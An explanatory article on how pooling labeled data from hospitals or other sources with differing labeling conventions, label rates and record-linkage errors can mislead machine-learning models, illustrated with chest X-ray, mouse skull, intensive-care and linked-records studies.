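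Theorists have studied label errors that are more common for some cases than for others, such as hard cases near a boundary. One standard version, Massart noise, lets the error rate vary from case to case but requires it to stay below one half everywhere. Between the two cut-offs, B supplies only 30% of the pooled labels. The pool therefore meets the condition by A's standard but breaks it by B's, under which 70% of the labels there are wrong. A difference of convention can thus be harmless for the source that supplies most of the disputed cases and harm only the other source.

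Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the available labels reveal about the wanted ones. For a yes/no label, their "relative signal strength" at a given input is

(probability of a positive label in the training data − ½) / (probability of a positive label under the wanted convention − ½),

or 0 if that comes out negative. Between the cut-offs, the pool's probability is 0.7. A's own is 1, so the signal for A's rule is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. B's is 0, which gives a negative number, so the pool contains no signal for B's rule there.

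Their main results concern a model's excess error, meaning its error beyond the lowest possible one. If the model simply fits the noisy labels, the excess is at most

ε + a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows,

where ε is the share of cases with little or no signal. For hospital B, ε is 20%. More records from A and B in the same proportions shrink only the second term, so the output between the cut-offs gets closer and closer to 0.7 and the model keeps contradicting B on a fifth of its patients. A cleverer training method does not help much. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that has only these labels can get the excess below half of ε, which is what random guessing on the disputed cases would achieve. A way out requires a different kind of information, such as a column that names the source, or cases that both hospitals have labeled.

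Larger models don't remove the conflict either. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) used 5,000 photographs from LVIS, an object-detection dataset, that two people had annotated independently. From the contradictions between the annotations, they estimated that the highest score any model could reach is between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100. The best existing models were already near the top of that range. Both annotators followed the same guideline, so the ceiling reflects mistakes and judgment calls as well as differing habits. It would probably be lower for sources with different written rules.

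Labeling errors that a hospital makes in only one direction can change a model's decisions even when they are random. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues show that label noise is guaranteed to leave the best decision unchanged on every problem only if it affects positives and negatives equally. Hospital billing is an example of one-sided error. At the median hospital in Rhee and colleagues' comparison, claims captured only 30% of sepsis patients. If claims missed the others at random, the best model trained on them would give an unmistakable case of sepsis a probability of about 0.3, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would never flag such a case. A model trained at the hospital with the highest rate, 54%, would flag the same patient.

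There is no comparable rule of thumb for labels from several sources. Diochnos lists them as a separate kind of model and notes that it has no universal condition on error rates. Some of this theory treats the sources as teachers who make mistakes at different rates. This assumes that they are all aiming at the same answer, which suits a team of careful and careless annotators but not hospitals A and B.

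### What knowing the source is worth

Zhu, Deng and colleagues do not make that assumption. They measure how much error falls when the best classifier has some information about the source as well as the input. The reduction is at most the share of cases on which the best classifiers with and without source information disagree. It is at least that same share with each disagreement weighted by the informed classifier's confidence, measured as the difference in probability between its two most probable labels.

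In the two-hospital example, the two classifiers disagree only on B's cases between the cut-offs, which are 6% of the pool. Knowing the hospital makes the labels of these cases certain, so the weight is 1 and both limits are 6%. Pooled accuracy would therefore rise from 94% to 100%. If a single classifier is right for every source, the reduction is zero, and dropping the source column does not lower accuracy.

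Their experiments roughly fit this pattern. One used sentences that annotators had rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with about 40% disagreement. A language model trained on the pooled ratings matched 49.1% of the test ratings. Adding the annotator's age, income, politics and nine other details to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. Twelve details may nearly identify a person, so part of this large gain could come from learning the habits of particular annotators, which would not help with a new one.

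A second experiment tested models on predicting the star ratings of product reviews. As a clue to the source, the model saw 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, and none of the test reviewers had appeared in training. This raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. A person's writing seems to reveal little about how generously they rate products. In the third experiment, the sources were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of thing. A dog has the same label in every style, and a short description of the style added nothing for the largest model of one family, which scored 98.6% with or without it. The benefit depends on whether the sources disagree about labels and whether the extra information reveals how.

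Chatbot developers also pool labels that follow different criteria. Raters compare two responses to a prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, whose scores guide the chatbot's training. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined a dataset in which raters judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include the criterion. They prove that standard training then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is how often each response would win against the alternatives, averaged over the criteria.

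What a model learns from conflicting labels depends on whether they are comparisons or numerical ratings, as well as on who supplied them. Suppose that 60% of the comparisons use helpfulness and 40% use harmlessness, and that a prompt asks for something dangerous. A detailed answer beats a refusal on helpfulness and loses on harmlessness, so it wins 60% of the comparisons and ranks higher, even if it is only slightly more helpful and extremely harmful. A model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings would instead converge to the average rating, so a severe harm could outweigh a small benefit.

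### One output for each dataset and finding

Under the mixture formula, pooling is harmless when every source would label the same input the same way. Cohen and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with a single network that had 90 outputs, one for each combination of five datasets and 18 findings, so it predicted pneumonia in the NIH data separately from pneumonia in CheXpert. The network turned each image into a list of 1,024 numbers. Each output computed a weighted sum of those numbers, using its own weights, and converted it into a probability. Each output's weights were trained only on labels from its own dataset.

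Comparing the weights of two outputs shows how similar their labeling conventions are. If the weights are the same, the outputs give the same prediction for every image, and merging the two labels would do no harm. The more the weights differ, the more often the same image gets two different answers. Cohen and colleagues found some similarity across datasets for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs, but the weights were generally very different.

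They then retrained the network to predict each dataset's labels with an added penalty that grew with the distance between the weights for the same finding in different datasets. Even with this penalty, the weights for five findings did not merge across datasets: mass, nodule, lung lesion, fibrosis and pleural thickening (a thickening of the lining around the lungs). Mass, nodule and lung lesion all describe spots or lumps in the lung, and one radiologist could easily call a nodule what another calls a mass or lesion.

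Scanners that render the same nodule differently could also lead to different weights. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is not the main cause because, when they tested models on datasets from other hospitals, more than half of the findings transferred well and the rest varied greatly. A change in the images alone should have affected more findings. That argument is reasonable, though a change of scanner might blur small nodules and leave a large heart perfectly visible. Rare labels are another possible cause. The Indiana collection has only 6 images labeled as a mass and 3 labeled as a lung lesion, too few to estimate weights reliably.

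Because of results like these, Cohen and colleagues recommend names such as "NIH Pneumonia". They argue that developers should not assume a prediction matches their own idea of the disease. They suggest showing a doctor the outputs of several models, along with where each one came from. In the two-hospital example, the doctor would see "positive at A, negative at B" instead of 0.7, and would know that the case is borderline and that the hospitals use different thresholds.

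They also advise against the common remedy of retraining a model on data from the hospital that will use it, because the model would probably just adapt to that hospital's biases. The mixture formula supports the claim that the model would adapt. Retraining on B's records alone produces B's rule and raises accuracy measured against B's labels. Whether patients benefit depends on whether 0.6 is the better threshold, which can't be determined from B's labels.

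## When does a model learn to recognize the institution instead of the condition?

In the two-hospital example, a small mark on the images helped the model because the hospitals used different cut-offs. Recognizing a hospital can lower a model's error even when every hospital uses the same cut-off, as long as the hospitals label different shares of their cases positive and their images or records look different.

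### How a hospital becomes evidence of disease

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 9% of the first hospital's images and 1% of the second's are labeled "pneumonia". A model that can recognize neither pneumonia nor the hospitals does best by giving every image a probability of 5%, for an average log loss of 0.199. A model that recognizes only the hospitals can output 9% for the first and 1% for the second, which lowers the loss by about a tenth, to 0.179, without using any information about the patients' lungs.

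The hospital stays useful after the model has learned something about the disease. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a positive label = odds at that hospital × how many times more common such an image is among the hospital's positive cases than among its negative ones.

If a faint shadow is five times as common in positive cases as in negative ones at both hospitals, the best prediction for a patient who has it is a 33% probability of being positive at the first hospital and 5% at the second. For an unmistakable finding that is 1,000 times as common in positive cases, the probabilities are 99% and 91%. The best prediction depends more on the hospital when the visible evidence is weaker, so we should expect models to use the hospital as a shortcut mainly for conditions that are hard to see.

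If the first hospital's patients really have nine times as much pneumonia, this is sound reasoning, and a doctor who worked at both hospitals would do the same. But the first hospital's radiologists might instead be labeling doubtful cases that the second hospital's radiologists leave unlabeled. The label rates would still be 9% and 1%, and a model trained on the labels can't distinguish a difference in prevalence from a difference in labeling convention. Two equally sick patients could then get predicted probabilities of 33% and 5% because their hospitals label differently.

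Knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor decide which of its patients have pneumonia, since they are all at the same hospital. At a hospital outside the training data, the clue may be misleading, because the model hasn't learned the label rate there.

### Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept 3,807 from Indiana University's network as an outside test. The share of images labeled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

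The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals together, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861 on the combined test set. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the positive images in the collection but only 20% of the negative ones, so when one positive and one negative image were picked at random, the positive usually came from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH.

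Pooling brought almost no benefit at either hospital. Models trained on one hospital's images scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH, each on its own patients. At Indiana, the pooled model scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.725 for the NIH model. Pooling may therefore have produced a real improvement there, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

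To test whether the gap in label rates caused the high pooled score, Zech and colleagues built five training pools of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every pool had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. In the table, the AUROC for ranking by hospital alone is calculated from the label rates, and the other two are the researchers' results.

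| Label rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Ranking by hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the rates moved apart, its score rose on the pooled test and fell at Indiana. The individual Indiana figures are imprecise, but the networks trained on the four unequal pools all did worse there than the one trained on the equal pool.

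A network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Some of the clues were obvious, such as the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH image, on average 36 out of 49, were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A single hospital can contain several sources. Another network perfectly distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia labels were more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model trained on one hospital's images can learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting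 pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues could not establish why Mount Sinai's label rate was so high, but they named two likely reasons. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Its labeling software was also more liberal, counting a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore probably reflects both prevalence shift and annotation shift, in unknown proportions.

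### Adding a second hospital

Zech's study covered one disease and one pair of training hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding a second hospital's data does harm. They used four public chest X-ray collections: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, which comes from Spain. They tested nine labels: seven diseases, "No Finding" and any of the seven diseases. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on images from that hospital and a second, then tested both on new images from the two hospitals. With twelve ordered pairs of hospitals, this gave 108 comparisons.

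The researchers divided the test patients into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the label, and scored each model by its lowest accuracy among the groups. This worst-group accuracy is low if a model misses most of the sick patients at one hospital, even when its AUROC or average accuracy is high.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%, even though the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test set and so made the training data more like the test data. The added images also made the training set larger, which usually helps by itself. When Compton and colleagues removed that advantage by cutting the two-hospital set down to the size of the original, the share of declines rose to 51%.

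A model that uses the source hospital as a shortcut should make a recognizable pattern of errors. For example, 40% of the CheXpert images but only 6% of the PadChest images are labeled as showing fluid around the lungs, so such a model will tend to predict fluid for CheXpert patients and no fluid for PadChest patients. Its accuracy will rise for CheXpert patients with fluid and PadChest patients without it, and fall for the rest. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others.

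Some of the declines may have another cause. Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold at which a model calls a case positive, and the accuracies were low, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia. Adding a hospital with few cases makes a model less likely to call anyone positive, so it misses more sick patients even if it cannot recognize hospitals. But this would raise accuracy for healthy patients at every hospital, while the shortcut lowers it for healthy patients at the hospital with the higher label rate.

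The harm varied by disease. Label rates for both pneumonia and enlarged hearts differ several-fold between hospitals, yet adding a hospital's data almost always helped with enlarged hearts and seldom with pneumonia. One plausible reason, based on the Bayes calculation, is that an enlarged heart is comparatively easy to see, so knowing the hospital adds less to what the image shows. Compton and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but they allow that differences in labeling could be responsible. Cohen and colleagues had earlier found enlarged hearts among the labels that were most alike across datasets, which fits the labeling explanation.

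For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm the lower its label rate was compared with the original hospital's. Predictions from a simple formula based on the disease and the ratio of the two rates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual change in worst-group accuracy. A developer can therefore estimate some of the risk before training by counting labels at each source.

The networks also contained enough information to identify hospitals that were not in their training data. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of each disease model. It separated any of the hospitals almost perfectly, while the same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. A network could also distinguish MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the middle of the X-ray, far from any written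 marker.

This does not prove that the disease predictions used the information. Compton and colleagues mention earlier work in which even an untrained network's features clustered by scanner, although that network had not learned any shortcut. The changes in group accuracy are better evidence because they reflect the models' predictions.

### Equalizing the label rates

If the problem begins with unequal label rates, an obvious remedy is to make them equal, which is called balancing. Compton and colleagues balanced their data by discarding images without the disease from the hospital with the lower rate until both hospitals had the same share of positives.

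Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm, but the balanced two-hospital model beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the other 12, the developer would still have done better to leave the second hospital out. Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discarded images. With balancing, worst-group accuracy fell in 27% of tasks, and in 16% when the researchers also held training set size fixed.

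Balancing can also fail for a reason other than lost data. Compton and colleagues point to a theoretical result showing that the label and the hospital can still be related among patients with similar images, even though balancing makes them unrelated across the whole pool. For example, a hazy patch may come from disease or from an old scanner that only one of two hospitals uses. Even if disease is equally common at both hospitals, a patch is weaker evidence of disease at the one with the old scanner, so knowing the hospital still helps predict disease. The result applies when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital was also hardest to predict from the atelectasis models' features, with 93% accuracy compared with 99% for the others.

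Balancing also makes the label rates equal but leaves the labeling conventions different. In the two-hospital example, hospital A labels 60% of its cases positive and B labels 40%. To match A's rate, a developer would keep B's 40 positives out of every 100 cases and about 27 of its 60 negatives. About nine of those negatives would lie between the two cut-offs, where A would label them positive. After balancing, a model can still determine the label of every borderline case by recognizing the hospital.

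### When a label comes almost entirely from certain sources

The shortcut is easiest to learn when some sources contribute only one label. In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Robert and Carol Schuler studied such a collection of 5,814 high-resolution mouse skull scans from 23 studies. Some studies scanned both mutants and normal mice as controls, while others scanned only mutants. Four surveys of natural variation between mouse strains scanned no mutants, and their mice make up 78% of all the controls.

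The Schulers trained a network on whole skulls from equal numbers of mutant and control mice to tell the two apart, and it classified 87.2% of the 422 test mice correctly. They then fitted a rule that used only the name of the study each mouse came from, and it scored 87.4%.

That result alone does not show that the network relied on which study a mouse came from, since two methods can be equally accurate for different reasons. Its mistakes are better evidence. It misclassified 4% of the controls from the strain surveys as mutants, but 68% (36 of 53) of the controls from studies that also had mutants, usually with a predicted probability above 0.99. Many of these controls belonged to lines derived from a common laboratory strain, C57BL/6J. In the training data, mice with that background came almost entirely from studies with mutants, where mutants outnumbered controls roughly four to one.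 The network seems to have treated resemblance to that strain as a sign of mutation.

The model's overall AUROC was 0.927. It was 0.992 among mice from strain surveys and mutant-only studies, where the study determines the label, and 0.729 among the 216 mice from the nine studies with both mutants and controls. Even the lower figure may partly reflect differences between studies, because most of its comparisons pair a mutant from one study with a control from another. Only three studies had more than five test controls, and the AUROCs within them were 0.85, 0.77 and 0.59.

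The same collection shows that a shortcut can produce errors that look like biological insight. The Schulers trained a second network to identify which of 16 genes or genetic elements a mutant carried. It was right for 84.8% of 132 test mice, and several of its 20 errors confused closely related genes, as you might expect if it had learned how mutations affect skulls. But each label came from a single study, and researchers tend to study related genes together, so a network that had only learned to recognize the studies would have made the same kind of mistake. Eighteen of the errors confused labels from the same study and strain, whereas random errors would have produced about two such confusions.

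Replacing the network with a conventional classifier based on the positions of 94 points on the skull did not help. The classifier also did well on the full test set, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on mutants and on controls) of 0.829, but fell to near chance among the studies with both groups. The Schulers conclude that the problem comes from how the pool was put together rather than from deep learning, and propose six checks for finding it.

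To test how well a network performs without the shortcut, the researchers selected 924 mice in which mutants and controls were matched by study, strain, stage of life and sex. A network retrained on these mice had an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 when it compared mutants with matched controls. When the researchers held out a whole study, the average fell to between 0.63 and 0.65. The network had therefore learned something about mutants, but less than the earlier 0.927 suggests, and it transferred poorly to new studies. The poor transfer does not prove that a shortcut remained, because different mutations change the skull differently. Mutants had larger skulls than controls in one study, but smaller or similar-sized skulls in others.

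The labels "mutant" and "control" also each cover different kinds of mice in this collection. The mutants include a line of selectively bred mice without any engineered mutation, and the controls range from a mutant's normal counterparts to wild-derived strains. The Schulers acknowledge that the collection is an extreme case, and they trained the original networks only once, on heavily reduced scans. Their results show that a model can rely heavily on a shortcut, but not how often this happens.

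Most developers of early COVID-19 detection models took their COVID-19 images from newly created collections and the rest from older, larger ones, according to *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), so a model could predict the diagnosis just by recognizing the collection. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) lists several models that were 93% to 99% accurate when developers mixed all the sources in both training and testing. The paper's own model had an AUROC of 0.63 on a source not used in its training. In some of the pooled datasets, the pneumonia patients also differed in age from the COVID-19 patients, so a model could use rib cage size to tell the two groups apart.

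### When more hospitals help

Intensive care provides good evidence for pooling. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict death in intensive care, acute kidney injury and sepsis. They used 311,400 stays from four sources: a hospital in Amsterdam, one in Switzerland, one in the United States (MIMIC-IV) and a collection from 208 US hospitals (eICU). They tested on each source in turn, using models trained on each of the other three separately and on all three together. Recognizing its training hospitals would not help a model in this test.

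The pooled model performed about as well as the best of the three single-source models. For sepsis, its AUROC was 0.014 to 0.024 higher at all four test sources. For kidney injury, it was 0.013 to 0.038 lower at all four, and for death the results were mixed. These figures are for one of the three types of network in the study. Matching the best single source is useful because a developer seldom knows in advance which source that will be. For sepsis in the eICU data, the single-source models ranged from 0.597 to 0.697, and the pooled model reached 0.711.

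Unlike in the mouse skull study, every source here contributed patients with and without each outcome, and the label rates, though unequal, were never close to 0% or 100%. Sepsis rates ranged only from 4.2% to 6.6%, compared with 18.6% to 41.7% for kidney injury. Sepsis had the most similar rates and was also the outcome that gained from pooling everywhere, although three outcomes are too few to establish a pattern.

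The researchers also applied one set of written rules to every source instead of accepting each hospital's own diagnoses. For example, they defined kidney injury as a specified rise in a blood measurement or a specified drop in urine output. Some differences between the sources remained. Two sources lacked usable records of laboratory cultures, so the researchers inferred a suspected infection there from antibiotics alone. The Swiss hospital recorded the rate of urine output directly, while the researchers had to calculate it for the other sources. This could be one reason models for kidney injury transferred badly to and from the Swiss data.

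The pooled models ranked patients reasonably well at the new source, but they still often overestimated patients' risk, which AUROC does not measure. We would expect this from a model that learned the average rate at its training hospitals and was then applied to a hospital with a lower one. Rockenschaub and colleagues could not say whether the rates differed because of the patients, the record-keeping or both.

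Adding data from similar hospitals is safer than adding data from dissimilar ones. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted death in intensive care at 12 of the US hospitals in eICU. The effect of adding one hospital's data on the AUROC at another ranged from a small loss to a gain of 0.08. To choose between hospitals, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its performance to measure how different the hospitals were. At one hospital, the AUROC was 0.842 with its own data alone, rose to 0.855 with the three most similar hospitals added, and fell to 0.826 with the three least similar. One of the least similar hospitals had a death rate of 1.9%, compared with 5–10% elsewhere. Before pooling, a developer can use such a classifier as a warning that a model might learn to recognize the hospital instead of the condition.

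The benefit may not reach every patient. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used the same US database. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Similarity between hospitals did not predict which groups would gain. Accuracy was lower where the share of a group's patients that the model flagged differed more from the share who had the outcome. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because a model that flags 20% of a group when only 5% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 15% of the group.

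*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares data from a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV and concludes that outside data or models help only when local data are scarce or unavailable. Simpler models transferred between the two hospitals more reliably than complex ones, which tended to fit local patterns.

Some outcomes depend so heavily on the institution that pooling data is a poor choice even with thousands of cases. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in the hospital will soon need intensive care. The models had performed excellently on new data from many institutions but did much worse at a single hospital. Models built with the same method from that hospital's own records did very well. The label was where the child was later treated, which depends on how sick the child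 is but also on the number of free intensive care beds, the nursing staff and local rules.

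## How do errors in linking records reach the model?

The shortcuts described so far arise when developers stack records of different people. Joining records about the same person creates another problem, because someone has to judge which records belong together. Mistakes produce false matches or missed matches in the training data.

### Linking people without a shared number

Linking records is easy in Scandinavia, where each resident has one personal number for health care, courts, taxes and schools. Many other countries have no such number. In the UK, the health service and the tax authority use different numbers, and education records don't reliably contain either, according to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017). Linkage staff have to compare names, birth dates, sexes and addresses, which people mistype, abbreviate or change.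 In Brazil, one database may hold a woman's five names and another only her first and last.

The simplest way to link records is with a fixed rule. The rule for English hospital records links two admissions if the sex, birth date and health service number all agree. If the number is inconclusive, a matching postcode can take its place under certain conditions. Such rules rarely link two different people, but one typing error in a birth date can stop them from linking two records of the same person.

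The other common method weighs the evidence from each field. Fellegi and Sunter gave it its standard form in 1969, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (Kamat and Gutman, 2024) describes it. It needs two probabilities for each field: m, the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Typing errors and house moves lower m. The value of u depends on how common each entry is, since two strangers have the same sex half the time but seldom the same birth date. The method multiplies the odds of a match by m/u if the field agrees and by (1 − m)/(1 − u) if it differs. The figures below are invented but plausible.

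| Field | m | u | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 | 0.03 |
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | 800 | 0.20 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Suppose two files cover the same 100,000 people. Each record in one file has one true match in the other, so the odds that a random pair is a match are about 1 to 100,000. Comparing each field multiplies those odds by a factor. If two records agree on birth date, surname and sex but not postcode, the factors multiply to about 8.7 million, and the odds become about 87 to 1 in favor of a match. If the surnames differ too, the product is only about 960, and the odds are about 100 to 1 against. A woman who marries, changes her surname and moves house between two records therefore looks like two people.

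Multiplying the factors is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of each other. Same-sex twins who live together agree on all four fields, so multiplying gives odds of more than 300,000 to 1 that they are the same person.

Someone must then decide how high the odds have to be to link two records. Fellegi and Sunter's scheme uses two thresholds. Software links the pairs above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and leaves the rest for people to check. Kamat and Gutman call the choice of thresholds subjective. A higher cutoff produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

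Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, ran several linkage programs on simulated files of 250 and 300 records that had 200 people in common and only four fields to compare. The most permissive program found 122 of the 200 true pairs and 126 false ones. A cautious one found 80 true pairs and 12 false ones. The researchers' own program found 114 true pairs and 26 false ones, though the simulated data followed the kind of model it assumes. Real files often have better fields to compare. Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues (2010), in *Data Linkage*, cite a systematic review in which probabilistic linkage found between 74% and 98% of true matches.

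### False matches flatten relationships

Suppose one file contains an input x, another contains an outcome y, and on average y = a + βx. A share λ of the links are false, and each false link attaches the outcome of a randomly chosen other person. That outcome has nothing to do with this person's x, so its average is simply the overall average, ȳ. Among people with a given x, the average linked outcome is

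(1 − λ)(a + βx) + λȳ.

Only the first term depends on x, so the slope is (1 − λ)β. If 10% of the links are false, a true slope of 2 becomes 1.8. Someone whose x is 5 units above average should have an outcome 10 units above average, but the fitted line gives 9. Adding more records doesn't correct the slope, because it only makes the estimate of 1.8 more precise.

The same factor applies to estimates of how well a treatment works. Slawski (2025), in *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*, proves that when the outcomes come from a separate file, random mismatches shrink the estimated average effect to (1 − λ) times its true value.

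For a yes/no outcome, the averaging applies to probabilities. If 5% of people have the outcome and 10% of the links are false, a patient whose true risk is 90% has a risk of 81.5% in the linked data (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 5%), and one whose true risk is 1% has a risk of 1.4%. The patients stay in the same order, so a model that only has to rank them loses little except precision. But anyone who reads its outputs as probabilities will underestimate the risk of the sickest patients.

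The coefficients of a logistic model, which predicts the logarithm of the odds, don't all shrink by the same factor. Suppose that half of all people have the outcome and 10% of the links are false. The probabilities in the linked data then all lie between 5% and 95%. Near a true probability of 50%, the log-odds shrink by about 10%. True log-odds of 2 become 1.68, and true log-odds of 4 become 2.65, a loss of a third. A logistic model fits a single straight line to all of these, so its slope depends on how many extreme cases the data contain.

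### When the mistakes are not random

Linkage software mixes up people who resemble each other. Suppose an outcome depends on age and blood pressure, and every false match joins two people of the same age. The mismatched outcome still reflects the right age, but not the right blood pressure. With 10% false matches, the coefficient for blood pressure shrinks by 10%. The coefficient for age grows and partly compensates, because age helps to predict the wrong person's blood pressure. If blood pressure rises by 0.5 units per year of age and its true coefficient is 2, the age coefficient grows by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The model would therefore underestimate the risk of a young patient with high blood pressure.

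The effect of linkage errors also depends on which columns come from which file. Slawski considers a study with a treatment, an outcome and background characteristics such as age. If the treatment and outcome are in one file and only the background comes through the link, mismatches cause no bias when everyone had the same chance of treatment, because comparing treated with untreated people doesn't require the link. If doctors treated older patients more often, the analyst must adjust for age, and Slawski finds that even a small share of mismatches can make that adjustment inaccurate enough to cause substantial bias. When treatment and background are in the same file, linkage errors can't affect the estimate of who was likely to be treated, as *Simultaneous Record Linkage and Causal Inference with Propensity Score Subclassification* (2017) points out, but they still attach the wrong outcomes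 to some people.

Raising the cutoff to remove false matches also changes who is in the data. Software can link people only with low confidence when many others share their combination of age, ethnicity and height, so a strict cutoff keeps mostly unusual people. *Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers linked two rounds of a US study of women's health in which 1,194 women took part in both and an identifier revealed the true links. Using the true links, they estimated that taking up physical activity changed the level of a hormone by −18 on the study's scale.

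At the cutoff Robach and colleagues recommend, the software kept about 500 pairs, about 10% of them false. Most of the estimates that adjusted for the women's characteristics were within 10 points of −18. At a stricter cutoff the estimates were around +15, which has the wrong sign. The researchers attribute this to the remaining women being unrepresentative. For bone density, the other outcome they studied, the true effect was zero and the linked data also gave roughly zero, since there was no effect for false matches to weaken.

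### What happens to a classifier

A shrunken slope doesn't necessarily change any decisions. For example, a rule that flags everyone with 2x − 10 above zero flags the same people as one that uses 1.8x − 9.

Linking errors change a model's decisions when only some of its inputs come through the link. Suppose a bank has the labels and half of the input columns, and an insurer supplies the other half. A false match gives a customer someone else's insurance data but leaves the bank's data correct. If the two sets of columns are unrelated, a linear model's coefficients shrink for the insurer's columns and stay the same for the bank's. The model then relies too little on the insurer's data, which tilts the boundary between the classes.

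Nock, Hardy and colleagues (2018), in *Entity Resolution and Federated Learning get a Federated Resolution*, calculated how far such a boundary can move. They treat linkage mistakes as a permutation, which puts the insurer's rows in the wrong order relative to the bank's. Any permutation can be broken down into swaps, each exchanging the insurer columns of two people. How much a swap matters depends largely on whether the two people have the same label.

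Linking errors do more harm when they swap records between classes than within one, because the best linear classifier depends on a sum that adds the inputs of people with a positive label and subtracts those of people with a negative label. Suppose two customers who defaulted have the values 8 and 10 in one of the insurer's columns, and two who repaid have 2 and 4. The sum is 8 + 10 − 2 − 4 = 12. Swapping the 8 and the 10 leaves it at 12. Swapping the 8 and the 4 gives 4 + 10 − 2 − 8 = 4, and the column looks much less useful for predicting default. Swaps within a class still do some harm because they combine one person's bank data with another's insurance data.

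Nock and colleagues prove that

relative change in the classifier ≤ (ξ/m) × T² × (1 + δ_P/δ_θ),

where m is the number of people, T is the number of swaps and ξ, which never needs to exceed 3, measures how much the swapped records differ. The term δ_P grows with the share of swaps between people of different classes and is zero if there are none. The term δ_θ is an upper limit on the margins of a classifier trained on perfect links. A case's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary.

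If linkage errors move a classifier's decision boundary only a little, cases far from the boundary stay on the same side. Nock and colleagues prove that if a classifier trained on perfectly linked records gets a case right by a large enough margin, the classifier trained on flawed links also gets it right. They call this immunity, and the margin it requires gets smaller as the dataset grows.

The theorem assumes a linear model with a sufficiently strong penalty on large coefficients. It also assumes that everyone appears in both files, so there are no missed matches. The number of swaps must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of people, unless the swapped records are nearly alike. With ξ = 3 and a million people, the limit is below 600 swaps, whereas a false-match share of 10% would take at least 50,000. The theorem therefore does not cover a database with a steady error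 rate, as in the case where the slope stayed at 1.8 however many records the analyst added.

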